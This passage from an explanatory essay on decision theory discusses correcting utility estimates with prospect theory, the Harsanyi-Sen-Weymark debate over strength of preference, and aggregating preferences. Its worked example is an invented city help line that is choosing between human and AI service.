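
But prospect theory also predicts that Ana would turn the offer down if the city asked her. Relative to her current situation, the weighted gain is 0.42 × 0.49 = 0.21 and the weighted loss is 2.25 × 0.257 × 0.51 = 0.30. An analyst who recommends the offer based on the corrected number therefore treats her predicted refusal as a mistake.

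### Whether the parameters carry over

The λ of 2.25 comes from 25 students choosing between sums of money in 1992, so it may not describe how Ana thinks about a help line. Later research has confirmed the general pattern but not the exact numbers. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) found an average λ of 1.955 across 607 estimates. Earlier meta-analyses found lower values, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). One found a λ of 1.31 for money gambles, and another found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, for choices between consumer brands.

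*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of probability weighting from 166 papers. On a scale where 1 means that people respond fully to changes in probability, the average was 0.68, which is close to the 1992 exponents. But the features of the studies explained only about a fifth of the variation between them.

The most useful of those features was the way researchers had asked the question. Tversky and Kahneman used lists of choices that varied a sure amount of money and held the probability fixed. Imai and colleagues report strong distortion with such lists, but less distortion, and sometimes the opposite pattern, with lists that vary the probability, as a standard gamble does. This comparison across studies can't prove that the format is responsible, but it suggests that the 1992 weights may correct Ana's answer too much.

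Estimates from health are a partial answer to the worry about money. Lipman and colleagues measured their students' choices about years of life and found a median λ of 2, with exponents of 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses. Loss aversion was about as strong as it is for money, and the weighting was much weaker. The next table shows what different parameters would do to the three callers' answers:

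| Parameters | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's, from money | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| The same weighting, with Brown and colleagues' λ of 1.955 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Lipman and colleagues', from years of life | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's weighting, with no loss aversion | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Ana should accept the contractor's offer whenever M is worth less than 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 to her, which is the case in every row. But if she has no loss aversion and only the weak weighting that Lipman and colleagues found, M is worth 0.77 and she should refuse.

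The reference point matters as much as the parameters. If Ana has grown used to B, both M and W are losses to her. λ then cancels, and her answer of 0.80 implies a value of 1 − w⁻(0.20) = 0.74, so she should again refuse. Lipman and colleagues note that some people seem to judge a standard gamble from its best outcome. An interviewer should at least ask which arrangement the respondent is using now and which one she thought of as normal.

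### People who don't fit the average

λ varies widely around its average. In Lipman and colleagues' sample, 72% of students were loss averse and 13% gave gains more weight than losses. The middle half of the coefficients ran from 1.00 to 3.52. Students may also differ from the general population. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (2024), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in representative samples of the US population and played some of the gambles for real money. They estimate that about half of the population will accept gambles that lose money on average, although most earlier laboratory studies had classed 70% to 90% of participants as loss averse. If Ana would accept such gambles, correcting her answers with a λ of 2.25 makes her number less accurate.

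One way to correct distorted answers is to measure each person's own distortions. When Lipman and colleagues did this, the gaps between the standard gamble and the time trade-off shrank from 0.09–0.13 to 0.01–0.04 and were no longer statistically significant. When they fitted the 1992 type of formula to each student's answers instead of using the measured weights directly, gaps of 0.09 to 0.11 remained. The sessions took about 55 minutes, which is a lot to ask of a member of the public. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, have since tried individual corrections for time trade-off answers in digital interviews with 150 members of the public.

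A help-line survey could use a shorter test. The interviewer offers Ana an even chance of waiting 10 minutes longer than she does now or x minutes less, and varies x until she is indifferent. If x is 20, her λ is about 2, provided she values each minute about equally. Probability weighting hardly affects this estimate, because the 1992 weights for a 50% chance of a gain and a 50% chance of a loss are almost the same.

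Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is right, however. The official Dutch value for the mildest health state in Lipman and colleagues' study is 0.876. The students in the study gave it an uncorrected time trade-off value of 0.665, and the correction lowered this to 0.492, further from the official value. Lipman and colleagues attribute much of the gap before correction to their young, healthy sample, and call for more research before anyone relies on such low values.

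### Doubts about the theory itself

Prospect theory may also be the wrong model of how respondents answer. Harrison and Swarthout conclude in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that the theory needs to explain laboratory data much better than it does. Its record in utility measurement is mixed. The 1992 parameters removed the whole discrepancy between the standard gamble and the certainty equivalent in Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's 2001 experiment, but did much less in the 2005 experiment with five methods. Under expected utility, between six and nine of the ten pairs of methods disagreed significantly, depending on the health state and its duration. The 1992 parameters cut this to between four and seven, and parameters chosen to fit the data cut it to between one and four.

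Some economists now suspect that probability weighting reflects difficulty in handling numbers rather than a preference. Imai and colleagues describe an experiment in which people showed the same pattern on equally complicated tasks that involved no risk. In another, the pattern disappeared when people saw sample outcomes from gambles that had already been fully described to them. If the economists are right, improving how the question is asked may work better than correcting the answers afterward. For example, an interviewer could show Ana 50 simulated results from the 80% gamble before she decides.

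### Whether an analyst may override an answer

Replacing Ana's own answer with 0.51, a number from a formula, looks like the kind of interference that Harsanyi's principle about a person's own preferences was meant to prevent.

Part of the reply is that the uncorrected number is also an analyst's interpretation, and usually a worse one than the corrected number. She said only that she found M as good as an 80% chance of B. Reading that as a value of 0.80 for M assumes that she follows expected utility exactly, which the evidence above contradicts.

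Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend the formula as a fallback, preferring corrected utilities to uncorrected ones when an interactive session to deal with the biases is impossible. When a session is possible, the interviewer can show Ana that her answers conflict, explain why, and let her decide which one to change, so that the final number still comes from her own answers.

Correcting for probability weighting seems easier to defend than correcting for loss aversion. Few people, on reflection, would want their city to treat an 80% chance as 61%. But Ana may think that taking a service away from people who rely on it is worse than failing to give them a better one, and if so, her loss aversion is part of what she values. Lipman and colleagues decline to call loss aversion irrational, although they correct for it. A city should therefore publish both the raw and the corrected values, and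 be wary of any decision that depends on which it uses.

### Checks to build into a survey

The interviewer can check for distortion by offering a choice with one plainly better option, such as M for certain against a gamble with a 90% chance of M and a 10% chance of B (with B and M swapped for Cleo). A respondent who takes the certain option has either misread the question or dislikes gambling as such. The interviewer should point out that the gamble can't turn out worse and then ask again. If she changes her mind, the interviewer should recheck her other answers. If she doesn't, questions with two gambles will suit her better. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because Diecidue and colleagues think that people may choose the better option when it is obvious and still let a dislike of gambling affect their other choices.

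Deleting everyone who fails may distort the results, because those people may differ from the rest. Bleichrodt and colleagues had to exclude 19 of their 65 students from the analysis of the worse health state because those students' choices implied that more years of life were not always better. The excluded students were the ones who valued that state least. Lipman and colleagues kept the 29 students who had valued a health state below another that was no better in any respect, then checked that the main results were the same without them. A survey should likewise report its results with and without the people who fail.

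**Repeated questions.** Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of their gambles with the same students in a later session, and the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55. If Ana answers 0.80 and later 0.76, the ratio of her steps falls from 4 to about 3.2. When repeated answers scatter in both directions, the analyst can average them and report a wider range. When most respondents shift in the same direction, they are probably learning or tiring, and averaging would hide the shift. The designer should then add practice questions or shorten the interview, and question a new group.

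Researchers can measure the value of M twice, once with a standard gamble and once with a choice between two gambles. If Ana gives 0.80 in the standard gamble and is indifferent between a 50% chance of M and a 30% chance of B, her two values for M are 0.80 and 0.60. A higher value from the standard gamble indicates that the certainty of M is inflating it. The two-gamble value is better to use, because Bleichrodt and colleagues found no sign that expected utility failed when both options were risky. Comparing the two values also tests the correction, since parameters that suit these callers should bring the values together. For linked questions, asking about one outcome directly shows whether errors have built up along the chain.

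Researchers can test the correction by leaving a few choices out of the calculation and checking whether the raw or corrected utilities predict them better. This only works for choices where the two sets of utilities give different predictions. The contractor's offer wouldn't work, because expected utility with Ana's raw answer and prospect theory both predict that she will refuse it. A choice between a 50% chance of M and a 30% chance of B, with W otherwise in each case, would work. If M's utility is 0.80, the chance of M is worth 0.40 and the chance of B is worth 0.30, so Ana should choose the chance of M. If M's utility is 0.51, the chance of M is worth only 0.26, so she should choose the chance of B.

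If the raw values predict better across the sample, the analyst should drop the correction. If the corrected values predict better, the analyst has some reason to trust them for choices that people weren't asked about. If neither predicts much better than a simple rule, such as always choosing the gamble with the smaller chance of W, the city should publish how people ranked the arrangements and leave out the utilities.

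## Whether accepted risk measures strength of preference

Even if Ana understands every outcome, takes probabilities at face value and never contradicts herself, her answer of 0.80 for human staff on the invented help line may partly reflect caution. None of the checks in the previous section would detect this.

### Two scales for one person

Let v measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another when no risk is involved, and let u be her vNM utility. Both put the outcomes in the same order, so u must be an increasing function of v:

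u = f(v).

Her choices between gambles determine u, apart from its zero and unit. They show only that f increases, because v never appears in them. The relative sizes of the steps between outcomes are the same in u and v if and only if f is a straight line.

Ana and Ben might have the same v, with W at 0, M at 0.5 and B at 1, so that the step from W to M matters as much to each of them as the step from M to B. But Ana is cautious, and will risk the fall to W only if the rise to B is at least four times as likely. Ben will take the same risk when the rise is only two thirds as likely as the fall. Their indifference probabilities are therefore 0.80 and 0.40, the same as before. An analyst who treats u as v would report that Ana gets most of what she wants from human staff and Ben gets less than half, although they want the same things equally strongly. Correcting the answers with prospect theory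 would move Ana to 0.51, close to the true value of 0.5, but it would move Ben to 0.24, which is further from the true value than his uncorrected 0.40.

The same difficulty arises with a single person. The economist Franz Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, a paper he revised in 2026, gives four explanations of one utility curve for wealth, each combining a different v with a different attitude to risk. Ana's answer of 0.80 has at least as many:

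| Value of M on the riskless scale | Step from W to M, relative to the step from M to B | Ana's attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 times as large | Neutral |
| 0.65 | 1.9 times as large | Slightly cautious |
| 0.50 | The same size | Cautious |
| 0.30 | Less than half as large | Very cautious |

### Sen, Weymark and Harsanyi

The dispute over these two scales began with Harsanyi's proof that, under certain conditions, the welfare of a society is a sum of its members' vNM utilities. The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. They accepted the mathematics but denied that Harsanyi had given any reason to think vNM utility measures how well off a person is.

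The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains Sen and Weymark's reasoning in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Squaring Ana's utilities of 0, 0.80 and 1 gives 0, 0.64 and 1, which rank the three arrangements just as well. The only loss is that their averages no longer predict her choices between gambles, and Sen and Weymark saw no reason why the averages of a well-being measure should predict them.

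Harsanyi replied in 1977 that Sen's proposal was only about words. He argued that if a government should choose policies by adding up vNM utilities, using those numbers while refusing to call them welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This is a fair reply to someone who accepts the rule for choosing policies and objects only to calling the utilities welfare, but it doesn't establish whether Ana's first step is really four times as large as her second. Even Greaves, who defends Harsanyi's conclusion, says Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's point.

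Harsanyi's account of risk-taking as a sign of importance is a better argument, but it gives only one possible explanation of Ana's answer, and the table lists three others. To rule those out, Harsanyi must also assume that a rational person's attitude to risk is fully explained by how much she values each outcome. Dietrich traces this premise to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that people should maximise their expected welfare rather than their expected wealth. Bernoulli saw that people need not be neutral about risks to their money, but he still assumed that they should be neutral about risks to their welfare. Ana could reasonably question that assumption.

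### Ng's noticeable steps

One way to defend Harsanyi is to find a scale for v that doesn't depend on gambles and then show that u matches it. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to do this by counting the smallest differences in happiness that a person can notice. If Ana could notice 40 steps between W and M and 10 between M and B, the first difference would be four times the second. In 1984 he argued that the utilities from people's gambles will match this scale if people can notice only differences above a certain size and their choices satisfy axioms much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

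Ng's result that accepted risk matches strength of preference depends on people treating every barely noticeable step as worth the same risk, wherever it falls on the scale. A cautious person takes more care to avoid a step down when she is already badly off, so anyone who thinks such caution is reasonable will reject Ng's assumptions.

Greaves has a different doubt about the scale itself. There might be many more noticeable steps between two states near the top than between two states near the bottom, even though people would ordinarily say both pairs are equally far apart. Ana might be able to distinguish ten grades of mild irritation and only three of despair, but care far more about the grades of despair.

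### Greaves's argument that there was nothing to miss

Greaves argues that Sen and Weymark's question has no definite answer. In her example, a team moving cube-shaped packages is asked whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant. Similarly, she thinks people who spoke of well-being before the 1940s had a fairly clear idea of better and worse but no settled idea of how much better. Harsanyi then gave the word a more exact meaning, as a physicist might by deciding to use "mass" to mean rest mass. On this view, he can't have got the scale wrong, because there was no earlier scale to match.

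She also gives a reason to prefer Harsanyi's scale to its rivals. Because u comes from rankings of gambles, it must have some connection with how important a change is, while a count of brain states or a hormone level might have none. She presents her conclusion about the meaning of "well-being" as tentative.

Greaves's argument is persuasive against anyone who claims that everybody already knows a precise scale of well-being. It gives less support to a survey of callers, because Greaves starts from a ranking of gambles by how good they are for a person, while an interviewer has only the person's choices. Suppose a compulsive gambler's choices imply that an extra $100 matters more to him when he is rich than when he is poor. Greaves considers it a platitude that $100 usually does more for someone on the breadline, and she can say that the gambler's choices don't show what is good for him.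 An interviewer who takes his choices at face value would have to conclude that the money matters more to him when he is rich.

Greaves's argument also makes the choice of scale a decision about how to use the term "strength of preference". Suppose Ana's gambles imply that one of her steps is four times as large as the other, but she insists that they are equal. Under Greaves's argument, we may call the ratio of 4 her strength of preference. We would still have to tell the city which ratio we had used, because it might act differently if given a ratio of 1.

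### Caution relative to strength of preference

In 1982 the decision analysts James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed keeping both scales and describing a person's risk attitude by the shape of f, the function that turns v into u. If f is straight, she is neutral to risk relative to her strength of preference. If f flattens as v rises, she is relatively risk averse, and if it steepens, she is relatively risk seeking.

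This can differ from her attitude to risk in minutes or dollars. Ana's certainty equivalent for an equal chance of 25 or 60 minutes was 40 minutes, just below the average of 42.5, so in minutes she is slightly risk seeking. Now ask her which wait lies halfway between 60 and 25 minutes in how much she would mind it:

- If she says 40, her choice only reflects how she values minutes, and she is relatively risk neutral.
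- If she says 35, a 40-minute wait is less than halfway up her riskless scale. She is accepting less than the gamble's average value in order to have certainty, so she is relatively risk averse.

Researchers can use Dyer and Sarin's distinction to investigate part of this philosophical dispute if they have a separate measure of v. They can't use it to settle which scale should be called strength of preference, and any error in the measure of v will look like an attitude to risk.

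### Dietrich's alternative measure

Dietrich tries to recover v from choices between gambles alone. He replaces Bernoulli's neutrality with the weaker assumption that a person's attitude to risks to her welfare is constant. If an equal chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good to her as a certain 1.4, then an equal chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as a certain 2.4. He proves that v must then have the form

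v = log(ρu + 1) / ρ,

where ρ is negative for a cautious person and positive for a risk-seeking one. As ρ approaches zero, v becomes equal to u, which is Harsanyi's case.

Suppose that Ana's ρ is −0.9375. Putting her utilities into the formula, and rescaling so that B is at 1 again, gives

v(M) = log(0.25) / log(0.0625) = 0.50.

For Ben, a ρ of 1.25 also gives 0.50. So if we know ρ, the formula can recover the riskless scale we gave them both at the start.

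To find ρ, Dietrich assumes that situations can be good or bad without limit, so v has no upper or lower bound. A cautious person's u then approaches a ceiling, whose height determines ρ. Ana's ρ would be −0.9375 only if no situation had a utility above 1.07 on the scale that puts W at 0 and B at 1. An interviewer can't discover this ceiling by asking only about B, M and W, the three ways of running a help line, so any value of M between 0 and 1 is consistent with some ρ.

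For money, analysts can estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to people's choices. Economists often use a family of curves in which a person's aversion to risking a given share of her wealth stays the same however wealthy she is. Whichever of these curves fits her, Dietrich's v is the logarithm of wealth, up to the choice of zero and unit, so each doubling of wealth matters equally. He points out that uncertainty about someone's risk aversion then creates no uncertainty about her welfare. But a cautious person and a risk-taker also get the same v by assumption, even if money matters to them in different ways.

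Dietrich's measure depends on the assumption that a person's attitude to risk is constant. He defends this by comparing caution to a character trait, since some people are fearful and others reckless whatever their circumstances. But Ana might be relaxed about a risk when she is doing well and very careful when her home is at stake. A more general version of his theorem allows for other patterns, and each pattern gives a different v from the same choices. His measure shows that choices between gambles can support measures other than Harsanyi's. In a small survey, it is more useful for testing how much the results depend on assumptions than for replacing u.

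### Comparing judged differences with gambles

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, measured both scales in the same people. They interviewed 50 economics students in France and analysed the answers of 47. The trade-off method, which cancels out distorted probabilities, gave each student a series of sums of money separated by equal steps in utility. The students also judged differences directly, with no gamble involved. Each named the amount that was as much better than the second sum in the series as that sum was than the first, and continued from there. The averages, in French francs, were:

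| Equal steps above 5,000 francs | From gambles | From judged differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the gambles) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences between the columns was statistically significant. The last 34 students also answered certainty-equivalent questions. On average, they considered 13,329 francs for certain as good as a two-thirds chance of the top sum in the series and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. Under expected utility, the value of 13,329 francs is 0.67. It was about 0.42 by the judged differences and about 0.45 by the trade-off method. When Abdellaoui and colleagues corrected the expected-utility figure with a typical weighting function, in which a two-thirds chance counts as 51%, it fell to 0.51. After the correction, all the methods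 agreed within the margin of error. The researchers cite a 1999 study of migraine that found similar agreement for health.

These results suggest that much of the apparent difference between u and v may come from distorted probabilities. If so, Harsanyi was closer to the truth than the raw answers to gambles imply. But the evidence is limited. The judged amounts were higher at every step and 12% higher at the last, and with only 47 people and widely scattered answers, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. It compared group averages, so cautious and risk-seeking students may have cancelled each other out. The gambles always came first and supplied the starting point for the judgements, and all the sums were hypothetical. Abdellaoui and colleagues also think the trade-off method may itself lead people to compare strengths of preference, which would make agreement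 less surprising.

Birnbaum, Thompson and Bean (1997), in *Testing Interval Independence Versus Configural Weighting Using Judgments of Strength of Preference*, asked people how strongly they preferred one gamble to another. All the gambles gave an equal chance of two sums. In one comparison, both gambles included $100, and the other sum was $74 or $8. According to expected utility, the difference in value is

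[½u(74) + ½u(100)] − [½u(8) + ½u(100)] = ½[u(74) − u(8)].

The $100 cancels out, so replacing it with $6 in both gambles should change nothing. But 100 students offered an average of $44 to have the better gamble when the shared sum was $100, and $24 when it was $6. Across three such comparisons, 86 of the 100 offered more on average with the higher shared sum. Another 57 students rated their preferences on a scale from −9 to 9, and 31 of them gave higher average ratings with the higher shared sum, while 6 gave lower ones.

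Birnbaum and colleagues explain this by proposing that people give extra weight to the worse outcome of a gamble. The $74 or $8 is the worse outcome when paired with $100 and the better one when paired with $6. They estimate weights of 0.63 for the worse outcome and 0.37 for the better. This is further evidence that caution can come from how people weigh outcomes rather than from how much they value money.

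Judged differences also had problems. The students offered an average of $17 to have an equal chance of $48 or $60 instead of $46 or $56, although the average prize was only $3 higher. They seem to have offered more because the first gamble was plainly better, so their answers partly measured how sure they were of their preference. Features that both options share can also affect judgements that involve no risk. In a 1974 study by Michael Birnbaum, people judged the difference in likeableness between an understanding person and an obnoxious one to be twice as large when both were loyal as when both were malicious. Callers might likewise see less difference between a human and an AI when waits are terrible than when they are short.

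### Ratings, payments, votes and response times

A riskless measure should be testable against people's choices between options they actually face, apply to the outcomes in the decision at hand, and not be affected by anything irrelevant. Each of the usual measures fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

**Ratings** are quick and can describe any outcome, but exaggerating costs nothing, and one person's "very important" may be another's "fairly important".

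Willingness to pay is easy to check if people must actually pay. But a poor caller may offer $5 for something that matters more to her than to a rich caller who offers $50. Offers are more reliable for comparing two changes in one person's life, although some people refuse to pay anything for a small improvement.

**Response times** may indicate strength of preference because people are thought to choose faster when their preference is stronger. They are easy to record, and Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, includes them with ratings and payments among the signals that might reveal intensity. But a long description, a distraction or a poor screen reader can also slow a respondent down, and people choose quickly when one option is plainly better, even if little depends on the choice. Gerasimou also doubts that people can say exactly how many times stronger one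 preference is than another. If he is right, researchers should use response times at most to rank preferences by strength, however precisely the times are measured.

**Quadratic voting** gives each person a budget of credits to spend on several issues. One vote on an issue costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, a person who wants the most from her budget will cast votes roughly in proportion to how much she cares about each issue. Someone who cares three times as much about reaching a human as about longer opening hours might cast 9 votes on the first and 3 on the second, spending 81 + 9 = 90 credits. Her vote totals also depend on what else is on the ballot, since a third issue would leave her fewer credits for these two.

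Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested some of these measures against behaviour. They randomly assigned 3,551 US adults to give their opinions on ten policies using an ordinary rating, a rating plus a question about personal importance, or quadratic voting with 100 credits. The respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to groups campaigning on guns or immigration. Four months later, some could also write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

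Quadratic voting best identified people who would act on their opinions. With ordinary ratings, most respondents chose the strongest support for gun control, whether or not they would give money to it. Under quadratic voting, the difference in donations between people at opposite ends of the scale was 0.59 standard deviations larger. Adding the importance question to the ratings helped less consistently, and its advantage over ratings alone was not statistically significant. The smaller follow-up did not show that quadratic voting was better than ratings with the importance question.

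The improvement came with a higher dropout rate, 6% for the quadratic vote compared with 1% for the other versions. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that two people who cast three votes each may not care equally. Their test concerns whether people act on their political opinions, and acting also depends on how much money and time they have. The test supports using quadratic voting to find out which features of an AI service people care about enough to act on, but it is weaker evidence that six votes indicate a preference twice as strong as three votes do.

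A further approach replaces chances with copies of the same outcome. Suppose that the interviewer asks Ana how many months of B, with W in the remaining months, would be as good as ten months of M. If she says five, then

5 × v(B) + 5 × v(W) = 10 × v(M), and therefore v(M) = 0.50.

This question has the same anchors as a standard gamble, and the city could actually run a short version of it. Greaves points out that the mathematics that gives u its scale also works without risk, as long as the value of each part doesn't depend on the others. It is doubtful that months meet this condition, because Ana might get used to W, find it more annoying after a month of B, or dislike a service that keeps changing. The interviewer should say that the months come in random order and ask whether the switching itself bothers her.

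### When to use both, and what to report

Ana's choices between gambles may be all the city needs when it is deciding whether to take a risk on her behalf. On her vNM scale, the contractor's offer is worth less than keeping M, but on her riskless scale, its 0.5 chance of B and 0.3 chance of M average 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, more than M's 0.50. If her caution is a considered attitude and not a misreading of the odds, the city has good reason to respect it and refuse the offer. A riskless measure would leave out that caution, which she wants the city to take into account.

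But when the city has a fixed number of staff hours to divide between keeping humans on the line and shortening the waits, Ana faces no gamble, so her caution shouldn't decide how much the city does for her. The designer should pair the gamble with a riskless measure in this case, and also before announcing that callers value one change "four times as much" as another or that one group of callers cares more than another. If older callers give higher indifference probabilities than younger ones but the same answers to the question about months, they may be more cautious rather than more attached to human staff.

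Both questions should use the same descriptions and anchors. Half the respondents should get the riskless question first, and the two questions should preferably be some days apart so that respondents don't just repeat their earlier number. The designer should decide in advance which measure will guide which decision, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever supports the contractor.

If the two numbers differ, the interviewer should look for the cause before attributing the difference to caution. A good next step is the two-gamble check for the appeal of certainty. If Ana's value for M stays near 0.80 in that check, she may be cautious in Dyer and Sarin's sense, or her riskless answer may be wrong. The interviewer can show her both answers and ask whether the steps still seem equal to her and whether she would still refuse the gamble.

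The city should publish both numbers under separate names, with the range of answers for each, and state whether using one instead of the other would change its decision. It shouldn't average them, because 0.65 would measure neither Ana's strength of preference nor the risks she is willing to take. It could report that Ana would give up human staff for a gamble only if it offered at least an 80% chance of B, and that she would exchange ten months of human staff for five months of B and five of W.

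## Comparing and adding preferences across people and groups

The city has to run one arrangement for everyone who calls the invented help line, whichever number it uses for Ana. So it must weigh Ana's and Ben's gains from B against Cleo's loss, and their answers to the gambles don't provide a common unit for doing this.

The unit of each caller's scale is arbitrary, so an analyst could multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten and still fit any answer he could give. But Ben would then have ten times as much influence on the sum of the three callers' utilities. *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond, 2013) points out that an analyst can shrink everyone else's scale enough to make any one person a dictator, whose preference always decides the total, and still fit every answer.

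Harsanyi's encyclopedia entry distinguishes comparisons of levels from comparisons of differences. We compare levels when we ask whether Ana is better off under M than Ben is under B, and differences when we ask whether Ana would gain more than Ben from a switch from M to B. Ranking arrangements by total utility requires only comparable differences, because raising all of Ben's utilities by the same amount raises every arrangement's total equally. We compare differences in daily life, for example when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. Many economists have nevertheless held that such comparisons are meaningless because nobody has direct access to another person's mind.

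Adding people's utilities would be controversial even with a common unit. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, object that adding utilities treats people like petrol tanks in an estimate of a nation's fuel consumption. Their book also contains Harsanyi's 1977 paper, which defends adding them.

### The aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts three conditions must rank social outcomes by some weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. For the help line, the conditions are:

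- Each caller's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The city's preferences between gambles satisfy them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for every caller, the city ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for some caller, the city ranks it higher. (Economists call this the Pareto principle.)

To see how the sum arises, suppose there are only Ana and Ben, and the city could give them different arrangements. Let the social value be 0 if both get W, 1 if both get B, a if Ana gets B and Ben gets W, and b if Ben gets B and Ana gets W.

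1. Ana finds M as good as a 0.80 chance of B. If Ben gets W either way, he has no stake in the choice, so the city must agree with Ana. M for Ana and W for Ben is therefore worth 0.80 × a.
2. In the same way, M for Ben and W for Ana is worth 0.40 × b.
3. Now let a coin decide whether both callers get M or both get W, and compare this with a coin that decides which of them gets M while the other gets W. Each caller has a 50% chance of M in both gambles. Neither caller minds which gamble the city picks, so the city must find them equally good.

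If S is the social value of M for both, step 3 means that

½ × S + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0.80a + ½ × 0.40b, and therefore S = 0.80a + 0.40b.

The same argument with B in place of M gives a + b = 1, but the conditions don't restrict the two weights any further. If a is 0.5, giving both callers M is worth 0.60. If a is 0.9, it is worth 0.76. When both callers get B, a is the share of the total value that comes from Ana getting it. This is the comparison between Ana and Ben that the city needed in the first place.

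Harsanyi adds a fourth condition, that the social ranking treat everyone alike, which makes the weights equal. This condition helps only if the utilities are already in the same units, because equal weights on arbitrary scales are arbitrary too. John Broome thought the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, while Richard Jeffrey thought it supplies them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it does neither, and the proof seems to support them. An official who satisfies the conditions acts as if she had compared Ana with Ben, but the theorem gives her no way to judge whether that comparison is a good one.

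Some philosophers accept the third condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles. Egalitarians, for example, may object to step 3 because the second coin is sure to leave one caller worse off than the other, while the first gives both the same outcome.

A more practical problem is that people often disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, stress that the theorem doesn't extend well to such cases. Suppose the city will choose between B and M either by tossing a coin or by waiting for news of a state grant, choosing B if the grant arrives and M if it doesn't. Ana prefers B and thinks the grant is likely. Cleo prefers M and thinks it is unlikely. Both would rather wait for the news than toss the coin, but only because they disagree about the grant, and at least one of them must be wrong. The city probably shouldn't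 treat this kind of agreement as binding.

Such agreements could easily arise over AI, since people disagree widely about whether a new system will work. A survey avoids the problem if it states the probabilities and respondents accept them. *Aggregation of individuals' preference intensities into social preference intensity* (Harvey, 1999) gives a parallel theorem about how strongly people prefer one exchange of outcomes to another. This theorem doesn't require shared beliefs about uncertainty, but a city that used it would have to measure strength of preference without gambles.

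### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had already published an argument in 1953 that does settle the weights. As his 1977 paper explains it, a millionaire who prefers capitalism because it suits him is expressing a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgement if he preferred it while assuming that he had the same chance of ending up in anyone's position. An observer of the help line would assume one chance in three of being Ana, Ben or Cleo, with that caller's tastes as well as her or his problems. If the observer satisfies the axioms, she will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility:

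⅓ × u(Ana) + ⅓ × u(Ben) + ⅓ × u(Cleo).

The observer has to put the three utilities into the same units before she can average them. Harsanyi thinks she can do this through imaginative empathy. He tells her to imagine each position together with the attitudes of the person in it, and to ask which combination she would rather have. She shouldn't judge Cleo's position by her own tastes, just as someone who hates fish shouldn't judge a fish lover's dinner by his own disgust. She might ask, for example, whether she would rather be Cleo under B, with Cleo's attachment to human staff, or Ana under M, with Ana's mild wish for shorter waits.

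This method relies on what Harsanyi calls the similarity postulate, the assumption that other people's basic reactions are much like our own after allowing for differences in taste, education and so on. No experiment can test this assumption directly, but he replies that we already rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all. He also thinks that we often have to compare people's needs despite philosophical doubts. For example, a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most, and such doubts don't justify giving it to no one.

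I think this justifies trying, but it doesn't show that the results will be accurate. Harsanyi expects significant errors about people from very different cultural and social backgrounds, and admits that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of some esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. An official who has never struggled to make herself understood on the phone may have just as much trouble imagining what W is like for a caller with a stammer.

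The observer may also be unable to take Cleo's place at all, because Cleo may have traits that the observer couldn't acquire without becoming a different person. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* therefore proposes replacing empathy with sympathy, an attitude of care and concern for Cleo that doesn't require the observer to become her. It also allows for many observers who disagree. Harsanyi expected careful observers to reach similar conclusions, but Mongin and Pivato note the economist Prasanta Pattanaik's objection that each observer brings her own attitude to risk, so a cautious observer and a bold one may rank the arrangements differently.

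Hammond suggests letting the observer choose between different chances of being each person. Suppose she would accept up to two more chances in a hundred of being Ana with M instead of B to avoid one chance in a hundred of being Cleo with B instead of M. On her scale, the difference between B and M matters twice as much for Cleo as for Ana. A city could put questions like this to a panel of residents who had listened to all three callers. The panel's answers would give definite weights, but another panel might give different ones.

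### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

The easiest method is to put each respondent's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1, and then add. This assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everybody. The table shows the results for the help line:

| Answers used | Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | M | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Raw | B | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
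| Corrected | M | 0.51 | 0.24 | 1 | 1.75 |
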